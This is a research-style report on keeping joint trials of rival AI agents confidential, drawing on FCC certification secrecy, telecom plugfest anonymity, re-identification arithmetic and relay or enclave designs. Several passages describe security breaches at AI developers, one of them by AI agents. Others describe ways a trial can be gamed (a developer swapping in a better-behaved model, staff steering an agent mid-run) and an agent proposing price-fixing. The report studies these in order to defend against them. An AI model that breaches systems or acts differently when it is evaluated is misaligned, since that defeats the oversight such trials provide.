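A contract can forbid what the Act permits, and breaking a duty of secrecy counts as improper means under the Act. But the developers can't ban all use of what they observe, because B has to change its agent in response to what A's agent did. The agreement would have to let B fix the tax clash but forbid it to train on A's messages. A lot of ordinary engineering falls between those two, such as copying a clever question into a prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over where to draw a similar line in 2025.

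### Breaches and insiders in 2026

The closest precedent for a leak through a host is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too dangerous for general release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would offer Mythos to a limited number of companies. A handful of people in a private online forum got access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from another company, Mercor.

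Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems. The intruders could use the model, but nothing in these accounts suggests that they obtained the weights. A neutral host would be another such outside environment, with its own contractors. Before this incident, Fortune had learned of Mythos from a database that Anthropic had left open to the public.

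Employees can also be a risk. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that federal authorities charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recording device behind a conference room television. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint doesn't specify what the engineer meant to do with any recordings, but such a device could record conversations about release plans and safety problems without access to a model.

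Later that month the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). They got in through third-party software. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's, says that Cathedral reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and never reached model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national-security implications and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme.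 Cathedral said it had minimised its access to data.

If Anthropic's account is right, it is reassuring about weights but much less so about the other items in the table. A host would probably keep schedules, scores and failure reports in the same sort of office software that Cathedral got into, and it would hold them for several developers at once.

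## How do telecom regulators and test laboratories keep unreleased devices secret?

Phone makers routinely show unannounced products to outsiders. Before a company can deliver a new phone to US customers, a laboratory must measure its radio emissions, a certification body must approve it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, must publish the approval on its website. The FCC therefore needs a way to keep a launch secret while giving the public proof that the phone meets the rules. A neutral host for AI agents would have to do much the same.

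### From prototype to sale

The FCC's *Approval Guide* describes two routes to market. For equipment that is unlikely to cause interference, the company responsible tests the product and declares that it complies. According to the FCC's *First Report and Order* (2017), such products don't appear in any FCC database. Phones must take the stricter route, certification.

Suppose a company finishes a prototype phone in January and wants to launch it in June. It first sends the phone to a test laboratory. The current rules, *Equipment Authorization Procedures* in the eCFR (the US government's online copy of federal regulations), require an outside accreditor to reassess the laboratory at least every two years. The FCC must also recognise the laboratory, and it won't do so if a company on certain national-security lists owns 10% or more of the laboratory.

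The laboratory's report goes to a certification body, along with the user manual, photographs of the phone inside and out, circuit diagrams and a description of how the phone works. The certification body may ask for a sample, normally one. It can't leave the decision to approve the phone to a contractor. Before approving it, the certification body uploads the whole application to the FCC's database, together with any request for secrecy. The approval, called a grant, takes effect when the FCC publishes it online.

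By then at least three outside organisations hold details of the design, though the phone can still go by a code name. The FCC ID that identifies it in the database combines a code for the company with a product code of up to 14 characters, which the company makes up. But the company's code is permanent, so once the grant appears, anyone watching the database can see whose product it is.

A company can ship phones to retailers before the FCC grants authorization. Under a rule the FCC adopted in 2021, the company can import up to 12,000 units of a device once testing is complete and it has submitted its application. Retailers can keep the units in their storerooms, with a visible label saying they may not be operated or displayed to consumers. The company must keep legal ownership of the units and have a way to get them back. It can therefore stock retailers first and receive the grant, which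 triggers publication, shortly before the launch.

### What the laboratory promises

Laboratories that test for certification must meet ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. It requires them to make legally enforceable commitments to protect all information they obtain or create during the work, including test results. The laboratory must tell the customer in advance what it intends to make public. Everything else counts as the customer's proprietary information, unless the customer publishes it or agrees to its release. If the law requires the laboratory to disclose confidential information, it must notify the customer unless the law prohibits doing so. Staff, contractors and committee members must also keep this information confidential.

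This is much like an NDA, except that a laboratory found to be breaking the standard risks losing its accreditation, and without accreditation it can't test phones for FCC certification. The standard isn't specific to radio, so a host of agent trials could also seek accreditation under it.

ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a procedure for receiving, protecting, storing and returning test items, and a way to tell them apart. It leaves the methods to the laboratory, which can identify a prototype by a code name instead of its real name. Radio laboratories use shielded rooms to keep outside signals from spoiling their measurements, and these rooms also hide the prototype. Returning the test item is a harder safeguard to apply to AI agents, because copies of a model's weights can't be counted the way phones can.

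A phone may also go through industry certification schemes, such as those run by the Wi-Fi Alliance, GCF and PTCRB. Contracts between the scheme, the laboratory and the manufacturer set the secrecy terms. Any scheme that publishes a list of certified products has the same timing problem as the FCC's database, because the listing must not appear before the launch.

### Two kinds of secrecy

Once the application reaches the FCC, the secrecy of each document depends on its type. The FCC's *Equipment Authorization and Electronic Labeling for Wireless Devices* (2015) distinguishes between short-term and long-term confidentiality. Short-term confidentiality covers details that anyone could learn by buying the phone, such as its appearance. It runs in 45-day periods and ends when marketing starts. Long-term confidentiality covers trade secrets that a buyer could not readily discover, and it can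 last indefinitely.

| Document | Secrecy available after the grant |
|---|---|
| Test report, radio-exposure data, ID label, cover letters | none |
| Photographs of the outside | until marketing starts |
| Photographs of the inside, user manual | until marketing starts, or permanently in special cases |
| Schematics, block diagrams, operational description, parts list | permanently, on request |

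(A block diagram shows the main parts of the phone and how signals pass between them. A schematic shows the individual circuits.)

The first row comes from the FCC's undated *Short-Term Confidentiality Policy*, which rules out secrecy for those items. The special cases come from FCC staff slides, *Equipment Authorization Administrative Issues* (2016). A company needs special permission from the FCC to keep the outside photographs secret permanently. For inside photographs and manuals, it must meet extra conditions, including selling the device only to buyers who have signed an NDA, because otherwise any customer could open the device and look inside.

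The test report becomes public on the day of the grant, so outsiders can always see which radio bands an unannounced phone uses and how strongly it transmits. The label filing can include a sketch of where the label goes, which may also reveal the shape of the case.

The FCC may soon collect more information about devices. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), a draft the FCC circulated in July, asks for comments on requiring lists of a device's hardware and software components.

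### Which limits are in force

The 2015 document proposed writing short-term confidentiality into the regulations, with a basic period of 45 days and a maximum of 180. It also proposed making long-term confidentiality automatic for the documents in the last row of the table. In 2017 the FCC adopted other parts of the proposal but not these. The FCC's *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2017) amends ten parts of the regulations, but not part 0, which contains the confidentiality rules. The *First Report and Order* left the remaining proposals for "a later time".

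The regulation in force, 47 CFR 0.457, sets no limit in days for confidentiality. Under the eCFR's *Records not routinely available for public inspection*, as it stood in August 2026, the FCC keeps the whole application closed until the authorisation takes effect, and the applicant can have that date postponed. After that, anyone can ask to see the application, including the test measurements. To keep something back for longer, a company must file a request under section 0.459, specifying which parts it means and showing that they contain trade secrets or other confidential data. *In Compliance Magazine* reports that the FCC's Enforcement Bureau called overly broad requests "unacceptable" and said it would dismiss them if companies didn't narrow them.

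The time limits come from the FCC's notices and staff guidance. A 2004 public notice, reproduced in full in SpectrumTalk's blog post *Equipment Approval and Early Revelation of New Models*, introduced 45 days of secrecy with the option of another 45. By April 2022, FCC staff were telling certification bodies that they could not extend secrecy beyond 180 days from the grant (FCC, *Publication Update & Administrative Notes*, 2022). A presentation from the FCC's laboratory, also titled *Publication Update & Administrative Notes* (Szeliga, 2023), gives the same limit and refers to guidance document KDB 726920. As of 2022, the FCC had never made this limit a regulation. A host could likewise put its time limits in an annex that is easier to amend than the main agreement.

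Suppose the FCC grants approval for the phone on March 1. The photographs stay hidden until April 15, or until August 28 if the company obtains three extensions. If the company launches the phone on June 10, it has to notify the certification body, and the photographs' confidentiality ends that day. But if the launch slips to September 10, the photographs become public 13 days before the launch. The company could avoid this by postponing the grant, which would also keep the test report confidential, but it couldn't deliver any phones until the grant took effect.

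Developers also postpone AI releases, so a host that copied this system would have to decide what happens when a launch is delayed. A fixed limit on the confidentiality period protects the public from indefinite secrecy, but a developer with a long delay could have its plans published before its product is ready.

### When filings gave products away

In a post from about 2009, SpectrumTalk's blogger complained that the press was learning about new wireless devices from FCC filings before their makers had announced them. One example was FlipShare TV, a video streamer from Cisco. The blogger assumed the manufacturers had never heard of the 2004 notice, and suggested they could also ask the certification body to delay notifying the FCC until the last minute.

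Apple dealt with the problem by announcing the original iPhone early. Steve Jobs presented it in January 2007, about six months before it went on sale, and told the audience that Apple would rather introduce the phone itself than have the FCC do it.

Some companies ask for secrecy only after the grant. Harris Corporation (2011) did so, arguing that details of its device could put public safety officials at risk and reveal trade secrets. According to Szeliga, if a manufacturer forgot to request short-term secrecy and its photographs are now online, FCC staff will consider hiding the documents again as long as the phone isn't yet on the market and fewer than 180 days have passed since the grant. After 180 days they refuse. The manufacturer must also acknowledge in a letter that the information was public and that the FCC has no obligation to contact other websites. Other sites do republish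 FCC filings, so hiding a document again may achieve little.

Competitors and others can also ask for documents that the FCC has agreed to withhold, and the FCC then weighs the reasons for secrecy against the reasons for disclosure. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) concerns a request by Skywave Networks to see another company's application for an experimental radio licence, parts of which the applicant had asked the FCC to keep confidential. A government institute that hosted agent trials could face similar requests.

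The early exposures came through the public database, and none of these accounts attributes one to a laboratory. This is only weak evidence that laboratories keep secrets well, because a leak from a laboratory would be harder to trace. But it suggests that a host should take as much care over its publication dates as over its NDAs, because a poorly chosen database default can reveal a product even if everyone who handled it kept quiet.

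### How far the comparison holds for agents

The FCC sorts information by whether a customer could discover it after launch, and a host could do the same. It would keep an agent's capabilities and release date secret until launch, and would keep the weights, the hidden instructions in the scaffold and the reasoning traces secret permanently.

Unfixed safety failures don't fit either category. Publishing them at launch would show attackers how to exploit the product just as customers started using it, but keeping them secret forever would leave customers exposed. They would have to stay secret until the developer fixes them or a deadline passes.

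Joint agent trials could also produce public proof of compliance, though less easily than phone tests do. The FCC can publish a phone's test report because the report compares the phone's emissions with published limits and reveals little about the design. Agents have no such limits yet, but the developers in a trial could agree on a pass mark beforehand. The host could then publish which versions it tested, on which tasks, and whether each pairing passed. More detailed scores would reveal more about the agents, such as Qwen's weakness as a seller in the supply-chain experiment.

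The FCC's public file also records mostly passes. An application becomes public when the authorisation takes effect, so one that the certification body dismisses stays out of the file. This does little harm for phones, since a company can't sell a phone that failed. But a developer could still launch an agent that failed a voluntary trial. If the host published only passes, customers couldn't tell an agent that failed from one that never took part.

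#### Customers can't take an agent apart

Short-term secrecy does the public little harm, because anyone can open the phone once it is on sale. Outsiders can never inspect a model this way if it runs on its developer's servers. More of its file would therefore belong under permanent confidentiality, and outsiders would have fewer ways to check the host's work. Models with published weights are more like phones, because outsiders can study them directly.

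The same difference affects checks after launch. Certification bodies must test samples of the products they have approved, and the FCC can ask a company for a voucher to obtain a sample from the marketplace. If a phone doesn't comply, its maker must report what it has done to correct the problem. A host could repeat its pairings through an ordinary customer account, but it couldn't tell from the outside whether the developer was still running the model the host had tested.

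An FCC certification covers only units identical to the tested sample, apart from normal variation in manufacturing. According to the eCFR, a company can change a phone's software without filing anything if the change doesn't affect the radio emissions. If a modification makes the reported performance worse, the company must submit new test results even when the phone still meets the limits. This works because the manufacturer can measure whether the emissions changed.

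It's much harder to know in advance which changes matter for an agent than for a device. A developer might think a short addition to a prompt is too small to report, yet one changed how agents played the cat-and-dog game. A host's certificate would therefore need to name the exact versions of the model and scaffold, and it could go out of date within days of launch.

#### A radio test needs no rival in the room

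The most serious difference is that a laboratory can test a phone without involving another phone maker. It measures the phone's emissions with its own instruments. For equipment such as Wi-Fi transmitters, the rules require any accessories needed for the test to be unmodified and commercially available. The FCC recognises that parts that pass separately can fail together, and a device with several transmitters designed to work at the same time must pass with all of them running. But one company submits the whole device, so no rival sees it.

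A host could follow the accessory rule and test each unreleased agent only against released ones. Wi-Fi certification laboratories similarly check a new device against a set of equipment from other vendors. But pairings between unreleased agents would go untested, as they do when a developer tests alone.

One FCC requirement is closer to cross-play. It covers two-way radios that can use the 700 MHz channels shared by different public safety agencies. Before selling such a radio, the manufacturer must have shown by testing that it works with other vendors' equipment, and must have either a declaration with a summary test report or a document explaining how it established this. So the FCC can require evidence that rivals' products work together without requiring a full record of every test. Radios are easier to test together than agents, because manufacturers know from a shared technical standard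 what signals to expect, while agents can write anything to each other.

Testing two companies' products together also complicates the laboratory's promise of secrecy. ISO/IEC 17025 treats results as the customer's information, which is simple when there is one customer, but a result from pairing A's agent with B's describes both products. If A agreed to publish it and B refused, the trial agreement would have to settle the matter, because the standard doesn't. The standard also requires that when a laboratory learns something about a customer from someone else, it keep the source secret from that customer unless the source agrees otherwise. This would hardly work in a joint trial, because B could often guess from the transcript whose agent had exposed a fault in its own.

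A supplier may want to support a manufacturer's FCC application with technical details that the manufacturer isn't allowed to see. FCC staff guidance used to list requests to keep such documents from both the manufacturer and the public among its exceptional cases. According to the 2016 slides, which give no reason, the FCC removed that item. The host of a joint trial would routinely get such requests. It might need developer A's reasoning traces to explain why A's agent clashed with developer B's, and would then have to tell B enough to fix the fault without showing B the traces.

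## How do multi-vendor test events report failures without naming the vendor?

Makers of communications equipment often attend plugfests, where several vendors connect their products, often prototypes, to find out whether they work together. Every failure involves at least two companies, and any of them may object to publishing it. Most organisers therefore publish how many tests failed but not whose products were involved.

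### How ETSI runs a test event

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) runs multi-vendor test events called Plugtests. Under ETSI's *How to organize a Plugtest Event*, all parties must sign an NDA before anyone may attend, and the technical report gives only anonymous statistics.

In May 2026 ETSI held its tenth Plugtests for mission-critical services, the push-to-talk, video and data links that police, firefighters and railways use over mobile networks. The report by ETSI (2026) describes how it worked:

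1. Vendors registered in January and February. Before joining, they had to sign an NDA and a set of conduct rules.
2. ETSI and the vendors settled the test plan in calls every two weeks.
3. From late March, vendors linked 36 remote laboratories to a hub at ETSI and tried their products together. ETSI left the results of this pre-testing out of its statistics.
4. In the week of May 18, they met at ETSI's offices in Sophia Antipolis, France. On the middle three days, ETSI's software partly randomised who tested with whom.
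5. In each two-hour session, the vendors ran the tests together and marked each one as passed, failed or not applicable, which meant that one of the products lacked the feature.
6. Every company in the session had to approve the session report before the results counted, and only those companies could read it.
7. ETSI added up the results and published the totals.

In 112 sessions at the event, 243 people ran 356 tests, of which 328 (92.1%) passed and 28 failed. ETSI named the vendors and published diagrams of who had tested with whom, but the diagrams don't show which combinations failed.

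The approval rule in step 6 stops one company from recording a false failure against another. But it also lets a vendor keep a bad result out of the statistics by refusing to approve it. The host of an agent trial could prevent this by recording the results itself.

ETSI reported on four other recent events in much the same way. They covered radio links between vehicles (ETSI, 2024), software that shares data between systems such as those of a smart city (ETSI, *1st NGSI-LD Plugtests*, 2025), video surveillance (ETSI, *Video Surveillance Plugtests*, 2025) and emergency calls (ETSI, *NG112 Plugtests 2026*, 2026).

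| Event | People | Tests run | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, September 2024 | 82 | 175 | 11 | 93.7% |
| Data sharing, February 2025 | 23 | about 120 | – | 88% |
| Video surveillance, April 2025 | 25 | 477 | 96 | 79.9% |
| Mission-critical services, May 2026 | 243 | 356 | 28 | 92.1% |
| Emergency calls, May 2026 | 20 | 134 | 12 | 91.0% |

(The 88% comes from a separate announcement by ETSI (2025).)

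These rates are easy to misread because they count tests, not products. In the video surveillance event, nine of the twelve basic tests had three failures each, so the same few pairs of devices probably failed repeatedly. Vendors also repeated some tests with longer cables, and these repeats account for 62 of the 96 failures. The rates also leave out tests that nobody ran, which made up 131 of the 265 tests listed for the emergency-call event. Hosts of agent trials should therefore publish the number of failed pairings as well as the number of failed tests.

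### Faults that belong to nobody

Some failures come from the standard that the products follow. The mission-critical report lists nine places where the standards omit a rule or are ambiguous or wrong. For example, they require a device to accept a message about location settings but don't define how it should reply. At the vehicle event, participants found that one standard lets cars vary how often they send status messages, while the rules for the radio channel require a fixed rate. The data-sharing event produced nine points for possible changes. One is that the standard doesn't specify which copy of a measurement to keep when two disagree and only one shows when the measurement was taken.

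ETSI can publish such faults in full because they don't embarrass any vendor, and it passes them to the committees that write the standards. The sales-tax clash in the five-developer example is this kind of fault, since each agent followed a consistent rule. Without naming anyone, a host could publish the remedy, which is to state whether a price includes tax. Agents have no comparable shared standard, so the host would need to find someone to adopt the rule.

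Some failures are caused by the products rather than the standard. The video surveillance report found no problem with how vendors had interpreted the standard. It traced some connection failures to mixing different generations of chips, and left the makers to fix them. Similarly, if an agent proposes a price-fixing deal, the fault is in the agent, and improving the standard wouldn't change that.

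### Trust and pass-only lists

SIPit, a series of test events for the internet-telephony protocol SIP, had no non-disclosure agreement. Columbia University's *SIP Interoperability Test Event FAQ* explains that the events relied on mutual trust. Attendees were expected to keep quiet about the features and bugs they saw in other companies' products. A press release named the participating organisations, but nobody published results in enough detail to identify the companies involved.

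To protect confidentiality, the organisers admitted only people who were building SIP products, normally two per product, and turned away journalists, recruiters and marketing staff. The events were held about every four months, so anyone who broke a confidence would soon have to face the same engineers again. Attendance grew from 16 organisations in April 1999 to 58 companies in March 2001, which suggests that most were satisfied with the arrangement.

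AI developers would find it harder to rely on trust, because their secrets are worth more and OpenAI and Anthropic have already disagreed over how one may use its access to the other's models. Naming the participants would also be a problem. The FAQ warned companies whose work was secret that they were "probably ill-advised to attend". Everyone assumes a large AI developer is working on its next model, but its name on a list of participants would suggest the launch is near.

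CableLabs, the cable industry's research laboratory, set much stricter rules. Its *Manufacturer Rules of Engagement* (2013) forbids visiting staff to reveal other manufacturers' results "directly or implicitly", even to their own company. CableLabs can bar offenders or take them to court.

Other schemes name only the successes. The PowerEOC Alliance, whose test plan ETSI adapted for the video surveillance event, certifies products and publishes a list of those that passed. EANTC (2026), an independent laboratory, tested network equipment from 12 vendors in Berlin early in 2026. Its report names the vendors in each successful combination and mentions failures only anonymously.

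A list of passes can still reveal failures. EANTC normally leaves out tests that only one vendor completed, but makes an exception when a combination that used to work fails and only one vendor's product still meets the standard. Praising that vendor reveals that at least one other failed. A host would also have to choose between ETSI's diagrams and EANTC's, because if it published both the pairings tested and the pairings that passed, readers could find every failure by comparing the two.

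### When the numbers identify a vendor

Anonymous totals protect companies only if there are enough of them. Among n developers there are n(n−1)/2 pairings. Each developer takes part in n−1 of these and knows how they went, so the number hidden from it is

n(n−1)/2 − (n−1) = (n−1)(n−2)/2.

If three developers compare notes, only the pairings among the remaining n−3 stay hidden from them.

| Developers | Pairings | Hidden from one developer | Hidden from three who compare notes |
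|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 28 | 21 | 10 |
| 12 | 66 | 55 | 36 |

With three developers, publishing only the total number of failures doesn't keep results anonymous among them. Suppose each pair of developers runs 100 tests and the host announces 30 failures in all. If A saw 10 failures in its own 200 tests, it knows that B and C had the other 20 when tested together. With five developers, A can work out only the combined number of failures for the six pairs that exclude it. That total still reveals each pair's result if none of their tests failed or all of them did.

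A developer can often infer more by reasoning about why its own agent failed. In the sales-tax example, six of the ten pairings fail if the host counts a pairing as failed when it fails with the roles assigned either way. A has seen its agent work with B's and fail with the other three, so it knows that three of the six hidden pairings failed. There are 20 possible sets of three. But A's engineers have read their own transcripts and would expect B's agent to fail with the same three agents as theirs. That accounts for all three hidden failures, and A has identified them correctly.

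Breaking the results down by feature makes vendors even easier to identify, because fewer companies contribute to each figure. At the emergency-call event, only one mobile device supported video, and three of the four video tests failed. The report doesn't name the device, but people at the event probably could. At the mission-critical event, three of the 24 tests of multicast (sending one transmission to many devices at once) failed, and the report lists only two suppliers of multicast equipment. If each test used equipment from one of them, either supplier could subtract its own failures from three to get the other's. This wouldn't prove who was at fault, since each test also involved other companies' products.

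ETSI's reporting software could also help participants narrow down which vendor failed. It gives every participant live totals by test, by session or overall, and participants can also see the schedule. A participant who saw the failure count rise during a session could look up which companies were in it. A host could prevent this by withholding all totals until the trial is over.

#### What outsiders could guess

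Outsiders have no results of their own to subtract, but they may recognise an agent by its behaviour. For example, even if a host had called Claude only "one developer's model" in OpenAI's 2025 results, regular users could easily have recognised it by how often it declined factual questions. An ability that only one agent has would also identify it, just as the video feature could identify the mobile device.

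Quoting the agents is riskier, because a model's usual phrases and layout may remain after the host has removed its name. Once the agent is on sale, anyone can compare the quotation with its output. Paraphrasing would remove most of the style but also some of the evidence. Before publishing a quotation, the host could ask people who know the products, or a language model, to guess who made the agent. If they guess right more often than chance, the host should paraphrase.

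### Which remedies work

Rounding the published figures hides developers' results only if the rounding is very coarse. In the three-developer case, 30 failures in 300 tests is a success rate of 90%. If the host rounds to a whole percent, A can still work out that B and C together had 19 to 21 failures. Rounding to the nearest ten points widens that range to about 5 to 35, but the public then learns very little.

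Leaving out a small category doesn't hide its results if the report still gives the total. If ETSI had dropped the video figures from its emergency-call report, readers could have worked out the three video failures by subtracting the nine in the other categories from the total of 12. Merging the video and audio figures would have been safer, giving five failures in 44 tests.

Delaying publication protects a launch date and gives developers time for repairs. But a participant can still subtract its own results from the totals, and the delay can make identification easier for outsiders, because by then they may be able to repeat the test with the released agents. ETSI (2026) announced the mission-critical results eight weeks after the event. A similar delay could easily run past the launch of an agent that was nearly ready at the trial.

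Pooling several rounds into one total conceals the vendors' identities only if the participants change between rounds. If A, B and C come to every round, A can subtract its own failures from the total and learn how many occurred between B and C, though not in which round. If D and E replace B and C in the second round, A can't separate the failures between B and C from those between D and E.

Adding released agents is more promising for a small trial. Suppose the host adds two of them to the three-developer trial, runs them through ordinary customer accounts and publishes one total for all ten pairings. Developer A sees the results of its own four pairings, and the other six stay hidden. Anyone can repeat the pairing between the two released agents, which leaves five hidden results. A can no longer isolate the result between B and C, because the other four pairings each match B's or C's unreleased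 agent with a released one. But all five involve B or C, so a high failure count would still reflect badly on those two companies.

None of these remedies affects the rival in the same pairing, which only a contract can stop from talking.

### Does secrecy lead to repairs?

Organisers defend anonymity by arguing that vendors won't bring unfinished products if a failure could cost them sales. EANTC considers confidentiality essential for attracting the latest products, many of them still in beta. It has a commercial interest in this view because it sells testing services and needs vendors to keep coming, but it also knows what vendors ask for. ETSI's 2026 mission-critical event was the largest in its series. These facts support the claim that anonymity attracts participants, although they don't show how many would have stayed away without it.

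The evidence on repairs is thinner. *Plugging holes*, an undated trade article by jscarbo, describes two plugfests for IMS, a system for carrying calls and other services over internet-based networks. Participants signed several layers of NDAs, including a personal promise of silence. A manager at Sonus Networks recalled that another company's products had failed at the first event and worked smoothly at the second, and doubted that that company would have got as far without taking part. This is a second-hand account of one company's experience.

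Success rates from different events can't show whether vendors fixed the failures. TelecomDrive's *Mission Critical implementations tested during the fourth ETSI MCX Plugtests* gives a rate of 95% for the 2019 event, compared with 92% in 2026. ETSI (2025) reported 95.5% for a related railway event in November 2025. The products and tests changed between events, so a lower rate may mean only that the tests got harder. To measure repairs, a host would have to rerun the failed pairings with the same tests.

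The data-sharing event suggests that repairs don't always depend on anonymity. Its report lists ten bugs that developers fixed during the week, under the names of the four products that had them. ETSI describes the tested products as a mix of open-source software and academic or institutional prototypes, and being named probably posed less risk to their makers than to a company about to launch a product. The report also named the bugs only after the developers had fixed them. A host could offer AI developers the same terms, which would give them a reason to fix bugs quickly.

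One objection to this confidentiality is that buyers don't learn which vendors failed. Thirteen organisations observed the 2026 mission-critical event, including the railway operator Deutsche Bahn and FirstNet, the American public safety network. They attended presentations, discussions and demonstrations, but only the vendors in each session received its detailed results. An organisation that buys radios for ambulance crews could attend the event and never learn that a radio had failed there. It could ask a vendor for its session reports, but those also describe other companies' products.

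Vendors advertise their own successes. Motorola Solutions headed its account of the event "Success at the 10th 3GPP MCX Plugtests", and TASSTA announced that it had confirmed its interoperability there. The Critical Communications Review (2026) reported that a third vendor, Caltta, had successfully completed a comprehensive series of checks. All three claims may be true, since most tests passed, but readers can't tell whether any of these companies was also involved in the 28 failures. ETSI certified no products or vendors.

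The objection is stronger for AI agents than for radios. A public safety network can run its own acceptance tests before it buys radios, but most users of an agent can't test it against every other agent it might interact with. Some failures could also harm people who never chose either product, and a host may have to report the most dangerous failures regardless of the NDA.

The case for anonymity is strongest before launch. Once a developer is selling an agent with a known fault, it has had its chance to fix it, and secrecy mainly keeps customers from protecting themselves. The host could also make anonymity conditional to deal with one-sided advertising, so that a developer that wanted to advertise its results would have to publish all of them, including its failures, with the other agents' names removed.

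## How can two agents interact without either developer handing over its model?

A developer that hands over its weights can never be sure of getting every copy back, unlike a vendor that takes its prototype home from a plugfest. The host of an agent trial therefore first has to decide where each agent will run. Each developer could run its own agent while the host relays the messages, or the host could hold everyone's weights in a secured facility. The agents could also run in trusted execution environments (often called enclaves), which are hardware-protected areas of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading their contents.

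| | Developers run their own agents | Host holds the weights | Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights | their owner | their owner and the host | their owner, if the hardware holds |
| Who can read the agents' messages | both developers and the host | the host | whoever the agreement names |
| What everyone must trust | each developer's honesty about what it runs | the host's staff and security | the chip maker, the data centre and the approved software |
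| Main extra cost | a relay and simulated tools | a guarded facility with enough chips | code review, and 1% to 63% computing overhead in published tests |
| Cheating that remains possible | swapping the model, steering by staff, logging the rival's messages | entering a model that differs from the product, theft by insiders | entering a model that differs from the product, tampering with the machine |

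### Each developer runs its own agent

The relay arrangement is closest to existing practice, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models through APIs in 2025. Each developer keeps its model's weights, scaffold and reasoning traces on its own servers. The host needs little hardware, but it has to trust each developer's account of what is writing the messages.

A cryptographic commitment makes lying about this harder. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string (64 characters for SHA-256, a common choice). The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its string, or to find another file that gives the same string. Before the trial, the developer hashes its weights and scaffold and sends the host the strings. The host learns nothing about the model,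 but the developer can't later present a different version as the one it entered.

If a file is short, such as hidden scaffold instructions only a sentence long, someone could discover its contents by hashing thousands of likely sentences until one matched. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to each file before hashing it, and keeps the number secret until it has to prove what it committed to.

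#### One order, message by message

In the five-developer example, A's agent leaves sales tax out of its prices and C's includes it. Suppose A's agent is buying chairs from C's.

1. A week before the trial, A and C each send the host hashes of their weights, their scaffold and the settings that control how the model picks its words. The host dates and stores them.
2. The host gives each agent a code name for this run, say Heron and Maple, and will give them new ones for the next. This makes it a little harder for a developer to follow one opponent through the trial.
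3. The host sends A's agent a task, which is to buy 40 chairs for at most $6,000, and sends C's agent a price list. It wrote both itself. The catalogue, the bank and the account books are simulations on the host's servers, so the agents can't spend real money.
4. A's agent looks up the chairs in the catalogue and offers $120 each, or $4,800 in all. Only the offer leaves A's servers, and the reasoning behind it stays there.
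5. The relay numbers the offer, records it and checks it before passing it on. It holds back any message that names a developer, contains a real web address or is far longer than the task requires, and one of the host's staff decides what to do with it.
6. C's agent accepts without repeating the total, and the relay checks and forwards the acceptance. In its own books, C's agent enters $5,184, because it adds 8% tax.
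7. A's agent pays $4,800 through the simulated bank. The two records now differ by $384, and the host scores the order as failed.
8. Each developer receives a log of the messages its agent sent and received and of its agent's use of the tools. Only the host has both sets of books, so it tells A and C that they disagree about tax.
9. After an agreed period for repairs and disputes, the host deletes the full record and the developers delete each other's messages. The host keeps the scores and the hashes.

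The host's relay should withhold suspicious messages but never rewrite them. If it added "before tax" to an agent's offer, the resulting order might succeed because of that edit, and the host would have tested its own filter instead of the two agents.

The host could also put a hash of each log entry into the next one and send the latest hash to both developers as the run proceeds. If the host later altered a message, the hashes after that message would no longer match the ones the developers had received.

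The developers mostly have to take deletion on trust. The host can encrypt each run's record with a separate key and then destroy the key, which makes the backups unreadable too. But nobody can prove that A kept no copy of what its own servers received.

#### Swapped models and helpful staff

The commitment fixes which version a developer entered, but it doesn't prove that this version wrote the messages. A could commit to its launch model and have a better-behaved one write them, or an engineer could watch the run and add hints to the prompt. Staff couldn't write all 240,000 messages that the five-developer trial needs from A alone, but they would only have to intervene at the few moments that matter.

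An auditor could check for this on the developer's premises. The auditor would confirm that the stored files match the hashes, then rerun a random sample of the logged messages with the same inputs and settings. If the developer interfered with a share f of its messages and the auditor reruns k of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 10% of messages are affected, a sample of 30 will include at least one of them 96% of the time. If staff stepped in on only 1%, that falls to 26%, so this check is much better at detecting a swapped model than at detecting occasional intervention by staff. Large models also don't always produce the same text twice, even with the same settings, so the check has to allow for some differences.

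In a confidential trial, a developer that swaps in a different model for the test mostly harms itself, because it learns nothing about the agent it is going to ship. The temptation to swap grows if the host publishes passing results or customers start asking for them.

### The host holds the weights

In the second arrangement, each developer delivers its weights and scaffold, and the host runs both agents on machines with no internet connection. Neither developer's engineers see the other agent's messages, so they can't log them for distillation. The test items also stay secret, and the developers' staff can't steer a run. The host can hash the files itself. But the host, or anyone who broke into it, could copy each developer's weights, its most valuable asset.

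Few developers seem likely to trust a host with their weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that many evaluators get direct access to weights for tests that require it, such as reading a model's internal activity. But for the most advanced models, this access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received such a model's unencrypted weights just to keep a benchmark secret. A host for joint trials would need even more access, since it would hold several rivals' weights in one place. The best host may be a facility that already guards state secrets, such as a classified government network.

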